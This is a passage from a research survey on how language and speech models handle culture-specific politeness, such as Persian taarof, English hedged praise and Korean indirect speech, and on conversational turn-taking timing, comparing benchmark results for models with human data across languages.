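Sadr and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. They also gave thirty of the scenarios to 33 people: eleven native speakers of Persian, eleven heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language, and eleven non-Iranians. These are the percentages of replies that met the expectation:

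| Who replied | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| The five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models scored much like a polite foreigner who takes every remark at face value. Such a person would fail most scenarios in the first column and pass most of those in the second. The models' high scores in the second column are therefore weak evidence that they can tell when taarof is out of place, because their usual behaviour happens to be right in many of those scenarios.

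The order of the five models is uncertain. About 315 scenarios call for taarof, but they are variants of only about 105 originals, so each score has a margin of error of between 5 and 9 percentage points. The gap of at least 40 points between the models and native speakers is far too large to be due to chance. (The published overall scores do not quite fit the separate ones. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6% where taarof was appropriate, so even 93% elsewhere would give it about 53.5% overall, but its published figure is 56.2%.)

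Native speakers also missed the expected behaviour in 18% of the cases that called for taarof. A model that scored 100% would practise taarof more consistently than most of the Iranians in the study. The benchmark accepts only one kind of behaviour per scenario, which is stricter than real life. An Iranian passenger can turn down the ritual at the outset without making a mistake. One of the works that Sadr and colleagues drew on describes speakers who do this to take the pressure off the other person and get a sincere answer.

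All five models date from 2024, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models do. The method and the comparison with people remain more useful.

### Polite and still wrong

The most useful result for measurement comes from Sadr and colleagues, who ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel that sorts text into four classes of politeness. It labelled 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore labelled this way but did not meet those expectations.

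In one test, a co-worker offers to share lunch and the model answers, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some." In another, a stranger in a grocery shop remarks that the good things are always on the top shelf, and the model cheerfully asks for help getting down a jar of saffron. The model should have declined the lunch and should not have asked the stranger for help, although the wording of both replies is fine.

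The taxi ride poses a different problem from the translated emails. Dan's request for a day off remains a request in Japanese, however many apologies surround it, but the taxi passenger has to perform a different speech act. Accepting would be wrong, however politely it was phrased. A test of stylistic sensitivity, which asks models to vary their style while keeping the core content the same, would therefore rule out the correct reply. A program that compares the meanings of sentences would treat the content as changed, although it arguably stays the same at a deeper level, because both people know that the passenger will pay.

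A judge that checks only for the right act can instead pass a reply that is ungracious. In one scenario a woman offers a colleague some of her lunch, and GPT-4o declines on the ground that sharing food would be inappropriate, "especially given our genders". Sadr and colleagues compared 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, and found that GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures were 46.4% and 32.7%. The gap may be partly because the models fell back on stereotypes, such as that men should pay, which happened to produce the expected behaviour. Scoring each reply for both politeness and the right act would catch some of these cases.

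Some expectations would also be risky for an assistant to follow when drafting replies for real people. In one scenario, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The model replied that it would look for a restaurant with other dishes, which counted as a failure because the employee was expected to keep such needs to themselves at first.

### Persian prompts and further training

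When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model did better where taarof was appropriate. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the three larger models, though Llama 3 lost 11.7 points. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof, and prompting them in Persian brought out more of it than mentioning Iran did.

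An Iranian who writes to a model in English may therefore get a reply with an English speaker's manners, even after mentioning Iran. This also complicates the comparison with people, because their scores come from the English version, and native speakers might have used more taarof in Persian too.

Further training on Persian text did not have the same effect. Dorna scored 40.7%, slightly below the Llama 3 model it was built on. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) found a larger drop in a later version of the same pair, using a test that asks models to accept or reject descriptions of behaviour involving 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. Llama 3.1 8B correctly rejected 73% of the violations, while its Persian-trained descendant Dorna2 rejected only 30%. Dorna2 was better at accepting proper behaviour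 (91% against 63%), so the training seems to have made it more likely to accept anything that sounded Persian. The test involves no free writing, but it shows why a benchmark needs cases where the custom does not apply or someone breaks it.

Training on taarof itself worked much better. Sadr and colleagues set aside 105 scenarios for testing and used the rest to improve Llama 3 8B in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good replies. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies, one appropriate and one not. They also tried simply putting twelve examples in the prompt. The percentages on the test scenarios were:

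| Method | Taarof appropriate | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6 | Not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 79.5 | 70.4 |

The scores in the last column also rose, so neither kind of training simply taught the model to refuse everything. That column covers only 27 scenarios, however, and the rise from 63.0% to 70.4% amounts to two replies. Supervised fine-tuning did hardly better than the twelve examples. On scenarios that called for taarof, the fine-tuned model scored 93.5% on those it had trained on but 59.0% on new ones, so it had largely memorised the training scenarios.

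The model trained with preference optimisation scored 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but the two figures come from different sets of scenarios. The trained model also did better on new scenarios than on its training scenarios (68.4%), which suggests some luck. GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-4 accepts as taarof.

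TaarofBench has two limits that better scores would not remove. The first is that it covers only a small part of one culture, an objection raised in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026). A model that has learned to refuse tea may still be unable to write to a landlord as an Iranian would, although the narrow scope does allow a clear answer key. The second limit matters more for taarof itself. Each scenario asks for a single reply, while the ritual consists of several. Some scenarios start partway through, with a host who has already offered chocolate a couple of times, but none follows a model through the whole exchange. A model could therefore pass even if it would keep refusing forever or accept as soon as the other person repeated the offer.

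### Hedged praise in English

Free replies can also go wrong in their choice of politeness strategy. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared people and models in English, using scenarios in which somebody has just given a presentation or concert and asks an expert how it went. Each scenario gives the expert's real opinion, from zero to three hearts, and may also give the expert the aim of being informative, kind, or both.

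In the first experiment, models chose among eight phrases ranging from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing". The larger models did well, with GPT-4o's choices correlating at 0.75 with people's, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reached only 0.41. When a performance had earned no hearts and the expert wanted to be both honest and kind, both people and Llama 3.3 70B, the model Zhao and Hawkins examined most closely, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad".

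When people and three of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote their own replies instead of choosing from a list, only 35 of the 1,248 replies softened a judgement with a negative in this way. The multiple-choice experiment had measured a device that people and models rarely use when they can write freely. This is a good reason to collect free replies first and build the options from them, which would also help a benchmark such as *Culturally-Aware Conversations*.

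A new group of 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's to the human's 66% of the time. Zhao and Hawkins then used two language models to label the strategies in the replies with Brown and Levinson's categories, and checked the labels by hand. As performances got better, people stopped hedging and simply gave praise. The models also gave more praise, but they still hedged and were indirect more often than people, even when a performance deserved all three hearts.

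It is unclear how much this matters. The strategies in preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly, so readers did not seem to mind the hedging. They may just have picked whichever reply sounded nicer, as Zhao and Hawkins suggest. A pianist who has to work out whether the expert liked the concert might be less pleased, but nobody asked readers to guess the number of hearts from the reply. That would be a simple test of whether hedged praise comes across as faint praise.

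Comparing this result with TaarofBench also shows that models' errors are not simply a matter of too much or too little politeness. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, was among the models that hedged too much when praising a concert in English. On TaarofBench, like every other model, it met Persian expectations in at most 42% of the scenarios that called for taarof. An instruction to be more polite might well increase the hedging without helping models meet Persian expectations.

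### Other languages and honorifics

*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* (2025) compared free replies by GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen to scenarios about identity, language and the handling of face. It found that the Western models were more direct and individualist, while the two Chinese models used more collectivist and high-context strategies. GPT-4 changed its style when the prompt was in Chinese, which agrees with the effect of Persian prompts on TaarofBench. The contrast between Western and Chinese models is harder to interpret because it relies on the same national frameworks that predict it. DeepSeek V3 did no better than the American models on taarof in English, so Chinese origin does not seem to give a model a general ability to handle indirectness.

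Honorifics should be easier to test than taarof, because a program can look for particular forms, as the Korean study of in-car assistants did by checking verb endings. But a correct form can still miss part of what a speaker wants to convey. In everyday Persian, a speaker may address one person with a plural pronoun to show respect, then break the usual plural agreement elsewhere in the sentence to add some closeness. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 used the respectful plural but did not break the agreement. A program that checked only for the plural would have marked GPT-4's Persian as correct, although it was stiffer than a friend's would be. GPT-4 is an old model, and the pattern is rare in written text, so newer models may or may not have learned it.

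*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand what a Korean speaker means by an indirect remark. "It's nice outside", for example, is a weather report to someone getting dressed but a suggestion to go out to someone who has been lying on the sofa all day. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, was right 71.9% of the time when it chose from a list of meanings and 65% when it explained the meaning in its own words. A model needs this skill to reply well, but the test doesn't measure whether its reply would have the right level of formality, which Korean marks with elaborate honorifics.

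### When the user is the polite one

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested how the user's politeness affects the model's answer. Their PLUM corpus contains 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, in five tones from friendly to condescending. They gave the prompts to five models and scored 22,500 replies on the average of eight automatic measures, such as coherence, conciseness and readability. In Spanish, every model scored best with blunt, challenging prompts. In Hindi, Llama 3 scored best with deferential prompts (0.630 on a scale from 0 to 1) and DeepSeek with condescending ones (0.587). Mehta and colleagues explain the results by the conventions of each language, such as a Hindi preference for indirectness, but this does not easily account for two models scoring best with opposite tones in the same language. Comparisons between languages are also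 doubtful, since the readability formula and the grammar checker were designed for English. None of the eight measures assesses whether the reply's tone suits its reader.

A user's manner can nonetheless change how much help they get. Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026), in *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, simulated 18,000 conversations between a cook and an assistant. Simulated users who showed interest and asked many questions got replies up to 90% longer, with up to 38% more pieces of information, than users who typed little more than "next". Some of this difference is expected, because a user who asks a question is requesting information and one who types "next" is not. The styles came from thirty real conversations with British and American cooks. Sixteen of the cooks were terse, and one constantly thanked the assistant and even apologised to it.

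### Cues that arrive over several turns

In all these tests, the scenario tells the model what it needs to know at once. People usually reveal their expectations bit by bit, through what they mention and how they react. Two of the benchmarks described earlier, CCBENCH and *CultureConverse*, try to reproduce this. So do Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, who let models meet the same kind of partner again and again. The three tests differ in where the cue appears and in what earns a good score:

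| Test | Where the cue appears | What the judge scores | Does style count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varadarajan and colleagues | In eighteen earlier conversations with the same patient | The share of a personal checklist that a health answer meets | In part, as some items concern ways of communicating |
| Tan and colleagues | In the user's messages, in three to five stages | Helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and avoidance of taboos | Not separately |
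| Liu and colleagues | In the partner's reactions, and in a score after each session | Whether the model followed the norm (−1, 0 or 1) | Only where the norm itself concerns manner |

Varadarajan and colleagues randomly chose which of its culture's values each simulated patient held, then derived the patient's habits from those values. For example, they linked an Afghan patient's reluctance to ask a doctor questions to respect for authority and a wish for harmony. A patient with both values follows this norm, a patient with neither avoids it, and a patient with only one is neutral. The earlier conversations never name the patient's background. They mention practices explicitly, such as leaving decisions to elders, but show communication habits only in how the patient talks.

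Missing these hints explains only part of the models' poor results. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 each patient's norms, it still met only 22.2% of the checklist items for norms that the patient followed, up from 6.5% with the conversations alone. The checklists may be unrealistic. Simulated Chinese patients followed or avoided nearly sixteen norms on average, each with its own checklist item, and few doctors would make that many cultural adjustments in a single answer about a skin rash.

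The models adapted more readily to the way Afghan and Nepali patients talked, but this is also less encouraging than it looks, because most of the advantage came from patients who did not follow the norm in question. A patient who discusses reproductive health without hesitation, for instance, needs only a plain answer.

In *CultureConverse*, the cues depend on how the conversation goes. For example, a Malaysian father planning a tea ceremony first asks what he should get from the hotel in writing. He mentions ritual items in his second message but doesn't say until the third that he will bring incense and an altar, which may break the hotel's fire rules. The model should notice the conflict without seeing the list of taboos that the judge uses. GPT-5.4 avoided every taboo and safety problem in 91.0% of conversations, compared with 87.7% for GPT-5 mini, although GPT-5 mini had a higher average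 quality score.

This design is closer to real use than a role-play about coffee, but it makes models harder to compare. The simulated user moves on to the next stage only once the model has dealt with the current one, so a conversation with a weak model may never reach the stage where the user mentions the incense. Tan and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its scores with people's on 1,250 conversations in which the assistant could see the hidden guidance. The judge may be less reliable when the assistant can't see the guidance, because those replies are more varied.

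The father also asks how to raise the matter with the manager and with his elders, and the model writes him short scripts. These scripts would be a good place to add a score for style, because he presumably should speak differently to the manager than to his elders.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can learn manners from experience. Their 1,264 scenarios are set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each, the model under test has a goal that it can reach only if its partner, played by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, agrees. The partner agrees only if the model follows certain norms, which nobody explains. For example, the model may have to present a business card with both hands and study the other person's before putting it away. After at most four turns each, a judge scores how well the model followed the norms, whether or not it reached its goal.

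The six models were small, with two to eight billion parameters, and most had negative average scores without help. A simple memory helped most. After each session, the model wrote down what the norm seemed to be, based on its score, and it could read these notes before later sessions. This raised the average of the best model, Gemma 4 E4B, from 0.13 to 0.34. Asking it to reason about the situation before each turn had no effect on its average. Every model scored highest for New Zealand and usually lowest for China and Japan.

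Liu and colleagues measured that improvement on scenarios the model was repeating with its notes from the earlier attempt. On new scenarios, the notes raised Gemma's score by 0.12 and Qwen3 8B's by 0.06. These gains are a better estimate of what the models had learned about the culture. The researchers also tried fifteen scenarios with invented norms, such as showing respect to children in all situations, to see whether the memory worked without prior knowledge. Gemma's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03, so it learned to break the norms less often but not to follow them reliably.

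The model receives a score after each session, which makes the task easier than learning from real conversation. A Japanese host who is put off by a guest's manner would not give a score and may show no sign of displeasure. A model that had to learn from the host's words alone might learn much more slowly.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the dialogues in Chinese, French, Japanese and Arabic. Without memory, Gemma's average for the four cultures rose from 0.08 in English to 0.12, and Qwen's rose from −0.27 to −0.15. On a scale from −1 to 1, these changes are small compared with the 32 points that DeepSeek V3 gained on TaarofBench from Persian prompts. The two results may not conflict, because Gemma and Qwen are much smaller than DeepSeek V3 and their instructions stayed in English. But together the results suggest that switching languages does not dependably make a model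 follow a culture's manners.

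## Turn-taking in speech and in text chat

None of the tests so far scored when a reply arrived, because few people mind waiting a moment for a written one. But a voice assistant may sound reluctant if it starts a second late, and it talks over the user if it starts a second early. The acceptable delay may depend on the user's language and culture, so researchers have begun to measure the timing of speech models as well as their wording.

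### The rules for taking turns

A turn is one speaker's contribution to a conversation, which can be a single word or a long story. The person whose turn it is has the floor. A gap is a silence between two speakers' turns, while a pause is a silence within one speaker's turn. In an overlap, both people speak at once. A backchannel is a short signal, such as "yeah", that encourages the speaker to continue. *Timing in Conversation* notes that researchers often do not count backchannels as turns, since the listener is not asking for the floor.

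Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson, the founders of conversation analysis, published the standard account of turn-taking in 1974. Their rules apply whenever the speaker reaches a point where the turn could end, such as the end of a clause. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, summarise them roughly as follows:

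1. If the speaker has selected someone to go next, for example by asking them a question, that person should start.
2. If not, anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue.

Under the third rule, a speaker continues only after everyone else has passed up the chance to speak, so pauses should be longer than gaps. In one large sample, pauses were about 140 milliseconds (ms), or a quarter, longer than gaps, so a long silence is poor evidence that someone has finished.

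A typical gap between spoken turns lasts about 200 ms, but a speaker needs at least 600 ms to prepare one word. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking.

People also read meaning into a late answer. Levinson and Torreira cite research linking gaps of 700 ms or more to unwelcome responses, such as refusals. In one phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers "Probably not" himself. A listener used to quick answers could hear reluctance in a reply that is on time by the other speaker's standards.

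### How much languages differ

Anthropologists had reported large cultural differences in the timing of conversation. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) tested these reports by timing responses to yes/no questions in video recordings of ten languages, from those of small indigenous communities to major world languages. In all ten, people avoided overlap and kept silences short. The same factors sped up responses in each language. For example, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and they responded sooner when the questioner was looking at them.

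The averages did differ across languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the overall mean as 208 ms, with Japanese the fastest at 7 ms and Danish the slowest at 469 ms. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that they experience these differences of less than half a second as dramatic.

Yes/no questions are easy to find in any language but make up only a small part of conversation. According to *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, answers in Dutch did not differ significantly in timing from a random sample of other turns. This supports using yes/no questions to study turn timing in Dutch, though the other nine languages could behave differently.

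According to *Human turn-taking development*, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022) compared 24 languages and found an average gap of only 59 ms. A different mix of languages, or of types of turn, could explain why this is so much lower than 208 ms. Some languages also seem to fall outside the range Stivers and colleagues found. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, the average gap between question and answer was 750 ms. That figure comes from just 62 question-answer pairs, and according to *Expanded transition spaces*, the methods were too different for a direct comparison.

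Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, cite a 1996 study by Clancy and coauthors which found that Japanese speakers used backchannels most often, followed by English speakers and then Mandarin speakers. They also report, from the 24-language comparison, that Japanese and Mandarin speakers both change turns with an offset of around zero. Because speakers of the two languages have similar turn timing but differ widely in how often they use backchannels, a broad label such as "East Asian" would be a poor guide for someone designing a voice assistant.

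### From a recording to numbers

To measure timing, researchers need a separate recording of each speaker. Suppose Karen phones Sato. She mentions a problem with a report, stops to think, and asks whether he can fix it today. He says "mm" during her first sentence and later answers her question, and she thanks him just before he finishes. A voice activity detector, a program that marks when somebody is speaking, would reduce the call to this:

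| Channel | Speech detected (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Karen | 0.0–1.8, 2.1–3.6, 4.3–5.8, 7.8–10.0 |
| Sato | 1.2–1.5, 6.1–8.0 |

The usual measure for a change of speaker is the floor-transfer offset, the start time of the new turn minus the end time of the old one. Sato's answer has an offset of 6.1 − 5.8 = 0.3 seconds, a gap. Karen's thanks have an offset of 7.8 − 8.0 = −0.2 seconds, an overlap. The ten seconds contain two changes of speaker and one backchannel, which are rates of 12 and 6 a minute. Both people speak at once for 0.5 seconds, or 5% of the time.

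The average offset is 0.05 seconds, although neither change of speaker had an offset that small. The Japanese average of 7 ms could likewise come from a mixture of early and late answers, so it does not mean that people answered at the exact moment a question ended.

The results also depend on where researchers set their thresholds. Three studies of Japanese and English use different thresholds: *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (Ohashi, Iizuka and colleagues, 2025), *DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) and *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026).

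| Study | Silence that splits one person's speech | What counts as a backchannel |
|---|---|---|
| Ohashi and colleagues | 0.2 seconds | No separate category |
| Nakata and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | Under 1 second, at most three words, within the other person's turn |
| Fukuda and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | 0.8 seconds or less |

With the first threshold, Karen pauses for a total of 1.0 second. With the other two, she pauses for only 0.7 seconds, because her short break at 1.8 seconds no longer counts. If Sato had said "yes, that's right" for 0.9 seconds instead of "mm", Nakata and colleagues would have counted it as a backchannel, and Fukuda and colleagues would have counted it as an interruption. Fukuda and colleagues' rule also counts a quick "No" in answer to a question as a backchannel, although Stivers and colleagues timed this kind of response.

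These rules are based only on when people speak, not on what they are trying to do. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) points out that an attempt to take the floor, a backchannel and a remark to a third person can all produce similar patterns of sound. It therefore labels them by the speaker's intention, which is possible because its conversations are scripted. In natural recordings, people have to judge the intention.

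Measurements of turn-taking in English depend heavily on the method. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (Cavalcanti and Skantze, 2025) reports an average offset of 300 ms in American phone calls. *SPEARBench* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 742 ms for people's answers to questions, excluding answers that overlap with the question. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of −281 ms in recordings of pairs of voice actors, which means that the typical speaker started before the other had finished. These English results span about a second, more than twice the difference between Japanese and Danish. Comparisons between languages therefore mean little unless they use the same kind of conversation and the same measurement rules.

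Using automatic transcripts would add to the problem. In *The timing bottleneck*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) tested five commercial or open speech recognisers on conversations in six languages. About half of all turns began in slight overlap, but the transcripts contained no overlaps. The transcripts also missed up to 15% of the speech, especially short words such as "mmhm". A researcher who counted backchannels in these transcripts would find too few, and would probably miss the most in languages that use many.

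### Waiting for silence

Many voice systems are designed to treat a fixed period of silence, about one second according to Inoue and colleagues, as the end of the user's turn. In the phone call, a system with a 0.5-second threshold would have started talking at 4.1 seconds, just before Karen asked her question. A one-second threshold would have avoided this, but the system would have answered her at 6.8 seconds, while Sato answered at 6.1.

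A threshold that suits one group can fail another. Suppose a developer tests a system on people whose pauses last between 0.3 and 0.7 seconds and sets the threshold at 0.8, so the system never interrupts them. A speaker of another language then pauses for 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 seconds, and the system interrupts three of the five times. A threshold of 1.5 seconds would prevent these interruptions but delay replies to all users by 1.5 seconds, which between people could sound like the start of a refusal. In Garrwa conversations, where about half of all silences last longer than 0.9 seconds, a one-second threshold would probably cause constant trouble.

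The developer can't set the threshold from the average speed of a language's answers either. Japanese speakers were the fastest to answer in the ten-language study, which might suggest a short threshold for Japanese. But in the recordings that Inoue and colleagues used, Japanese speakers paused for longer within their turns than English or Mandarin speakers did. A short threshold would have cut them off. (The Japanese recordings were role-played consultations with a travel agent, and the others were ordinary phone calls, so the long pauses may belong to the task.)

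Inoue and colleagues tested a more flexible approach called voice activity projection. Their model takes in up to 20 seconds of audio from both speakers and predicts who will speak over the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four periods and marks each speaker as talking or silent in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. The researchers scored the model by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the pattern that occurred. A lower loss is better, and giving every pattern equal probability would score 5.55.

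| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.39 | 3.40 | 2.96 |
| Mandarin | 2.84 | 2.82 | 3.10 |
| Japanese | 3.31 | 4.00 | 2.33 |
| All three | 2.40 | 2.83 | 2.27 |

A loss of 2.82 means that the model typically gave the right pattern a probability of about 6%, and a loss of 3.40 means about 3%. The English model therefore gave the right Mandarin pattern roughly half the probability that a model trained on Mandarin did. The English and Mandarin recordings were both phone calls, so the unusual Japanese task cannot explain this drop. The model trained on all three languages did about as well as each single-language model, though it had three times as much training data. It had also learned to tell the languages apart, which would help with a Japanese speaker talking in Japanese, but perhaps not with one who speaks English with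 Japanese timing.

Newer speech models no longer need an explicit threshold. A full-duplex model can listen and talk at the same time, so it can in principle start whenever the conversation calls for it, but silence still strongly influences when it does. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, turned the rules of Sacks and his coauthors into test conditions, using English monologues that differed only in one sentence. PersonaPlex, an open model, started speaking in 10% of cases after a neutral sentence and in 83% when 1.5 seconds of silence followed it. When the speaker said "that's all from me" and carried on without a pause, it started in only 17%. MiniCPM-o 4.5 went from 0% to 98% with the silence and did not react to the words. These models may therefore still interrupt people who pause for longer than is usual in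 the models' training data.

### Speech models in Japanese

Japanese is the best-studied test of whether a speech model can pick up another language's timing. Ohashi and colleagues built J-Moshi by training Moshi, an English full-duplex model, on Japanese conversations. They gave it the first ten seconds of 709 recordings and had it generate the next twenty, with both voices. They then compared the results with the real recordings and with published figures for the English Moshi:

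| Seconds per minute | Overlap | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| J-Moshi | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| People speaking Japanese | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Moshi (English) | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| People speaking English | 3.3 | 6.4 |

J-Moshi overlapped more than Moshi, just as Japanese speakers overlap more than English speakers, but its overlap was only 62% of the human figure. It also paused for almost twice as long as people did. Listeners rated its conversations 2.67 out of 5 for naturalness and real ones 4.46, so matching one timing statistic more closely is not enough to make a conversation sound natural. J-Moshi produced both sides of the conversation, so the test shows that it had learned something about how Japanese conversations sound but doesn't show whether it would time its replies well with a real person.

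Nakata and colleagues found similar differences between people in a much larger collection. They gathered 415,000 hours of two-person podcast conversation in Japanese and English and measured a sample of about 1,600 clips:

| Measure | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of speaker per minute | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Average turn (seconds) | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| Backchannels per minute | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Time when both speak | 21% | 10% |
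| Changes of speaker that overlap | 50% | 48% |

The last two rows are consistent with each other. Japanese speakers were hardly more likely to start early at any given change of turn, but they changed turns more often and used more backchannels, so each minute had more occasions for overlap. A model that learned to start every turn earlier would raise its overlap figure without reproducing these more frequent turn changes and backchannels.

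The podcasts were single mixed recordings, which Nakata and colleagues separated into two voices with software. If one voice leaks into the other channel, the detector will register both people talking when only one is. The separation worked less well in Japanese, so part of the difference in simultaneous speech may be an error. The ratio between the languages is plausible, since it is close to the ratio for human speech in Ohashi and colleagues' comparison. The levels are less certain, because both podcast figures are more than one and a half times as high as those in that comparison, where people overlapped 13.5% of the time in Japanese and 5.5% in English.

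### Telling a pause from the end of a turn

*M3-DuplexBench* tests how models behave when a person is speaking to them. Fukuda and colleagues play one side of a recorded conversation to a model and check whether it starts talking at two kinds of moment: when the original partner took over, and when the speaker only paused. A good model should take nearly all of the real turn ends and few of the pauses. These are some results for casual conversation:

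| Model | Language | Turn ends taken | Pauses taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-Moshi | Japanese | 84.0% | 69.1% |
| J-Moshi | Japanese | 31.5% | 22.8% |
| PersonaPlex | English | 89.2% | 33.3% |
| DuplexCascade | English | 69.6% | 0.3% |
| Freeze-Omni | English | 80.0% | 61.8% |

LLM-jp-Moshi, another Japanese descendant of Moshi, seems to start speaking at any silence, while J-Moshi mostly stays quiet. Neither distinguishes pauses from turn ends well, but neither does Freeze-Omni in English. The scoring also makes every model look better at this than it is. A response to the end of a turn counts if it comes within ten seconds, but a response to a pause counts only if it comes before the speaker resumes. A model that started talking at random moments would therefore be scored as responding to more turn ends than pauses.

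The weak Japanese results depend heavily on the set-up. In the test above, the recorded speaker goes on as if the original partner had answered, whatever the model has said. The conversation can soon stop making sense. Fukuda and colleagues also tried giving the models no earlier conversation, and giving them the original partner's words as if they were the model's own. The percentage of turn ends taken minus the percentage of pauses taken was:

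| Model | Own earlier replies | No earlier conversation | Original partner's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-Moshi | 14.9 | 67.8 | 61.6 |
| J-Moshi | 8.7 | 46.5 | 26.8 |
| Moshi (English) | 47.6 | 2.5 | 54.0 |
| PersonaPlex (English) | 55.9 | 62.1 | 66.9 |

LLM-jp-Moshi tells pauses from turn ends about as well as PersonaPlex when it is given a coherent conversation or none at all. Its much worse score of 69.1% on pauses is probably because it performs badly when its own replies do not fit the recording. A live user would react to those replies, so neither set of figures shows exactly how the model would behave in use.

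The benchmark also checks whether a model keeps talking through a listener's backchannel and stops for a real interruption. PersonaPlex kept talking for an average of 4.1 seconds after a backchannel and 2.1 seconds after an interruption. The two Japanese models kept talking for nearly the same time in both cases, between 2.4 and 3.1 seconds. Mistaking backchannels for interruptions would be especially disruptive in Japanese, because listeners use so many backchannels. In English, Jiang and colleagues found that turn-taking systems raised the most false alarms about interruptions in casual conversation, which had the most backchannels. *M3-DuplexBench* does not score whether the model produces its own backchannels, though Japanese speakers may feel their absence more than English speakers would.

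### When silence or overlap is the right response

Most benchmarks treat a quick reply after a finished turn as correct, and silence or early speech as mistakes. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) argues that the right timing depends on what the speaker wants. A rhetorical question needs no answer, someone who trails off in thought may want time, and a listener can help by finishing a sentence that a friend is struggling with. For the paper's benchmark, TACT, people labeled 9,728 moments in English conversations with one of six intentions. Each intention is given a probability to allow for disagreement.

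For each intention they estimated when people respond, if at all. A question that calls for an immediate answer usually gets one within half a second or so, and silence is acceptable only 5% of the time. A question that calls for reflection has a typical delay of 1.9 seconds. After a rhetorical question, silence is acceptable 85% of the time. When the speaker invites a backchannel or a helpful completion, most responses begin before the turn has ended. The penalty for a model that starts speaking at time *y* is

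penalty = ∫ *w*(*t*) [*P*(*t*) − 1(*y* ≤ *t*)]² d*t*

*P*(*t*) is the expected share of people who would have responded by time *t*. The second term is 0 until the model starts speaking and 1 afterwards, and *w*(*t*) gives more weight to the moments that matter most for that intention. After a rhetorical question, *P* never rises above 0.15, so a silent model is at most 0.15 away from the human curve. A model that answers immediately is at least 0.85 away for nearly the whole period.

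The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47 overall, compared with 0.86 for people. People replied within a second to 78% of the questions that needed an immediate answer, but to only 7% of the rhetorical ones. Moshi replied within a second to at least 95% of questions that needed reflection or were rhetorical. The systems also seldom spoke early when they should have. People began 63% of invited backchannels while the other speaker was still talking, compared with 14% for PersonaPlex and under 6% for the other systems.

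TACT's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for conventional scoring. This is good evidence for taking intention into account, at least in English. Cultures could differ in whether they judge a silence thoughtful or awkward, and Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge that they estimated their timing curves from English conversations alone. They suggest that others refit the curves where norms differ.

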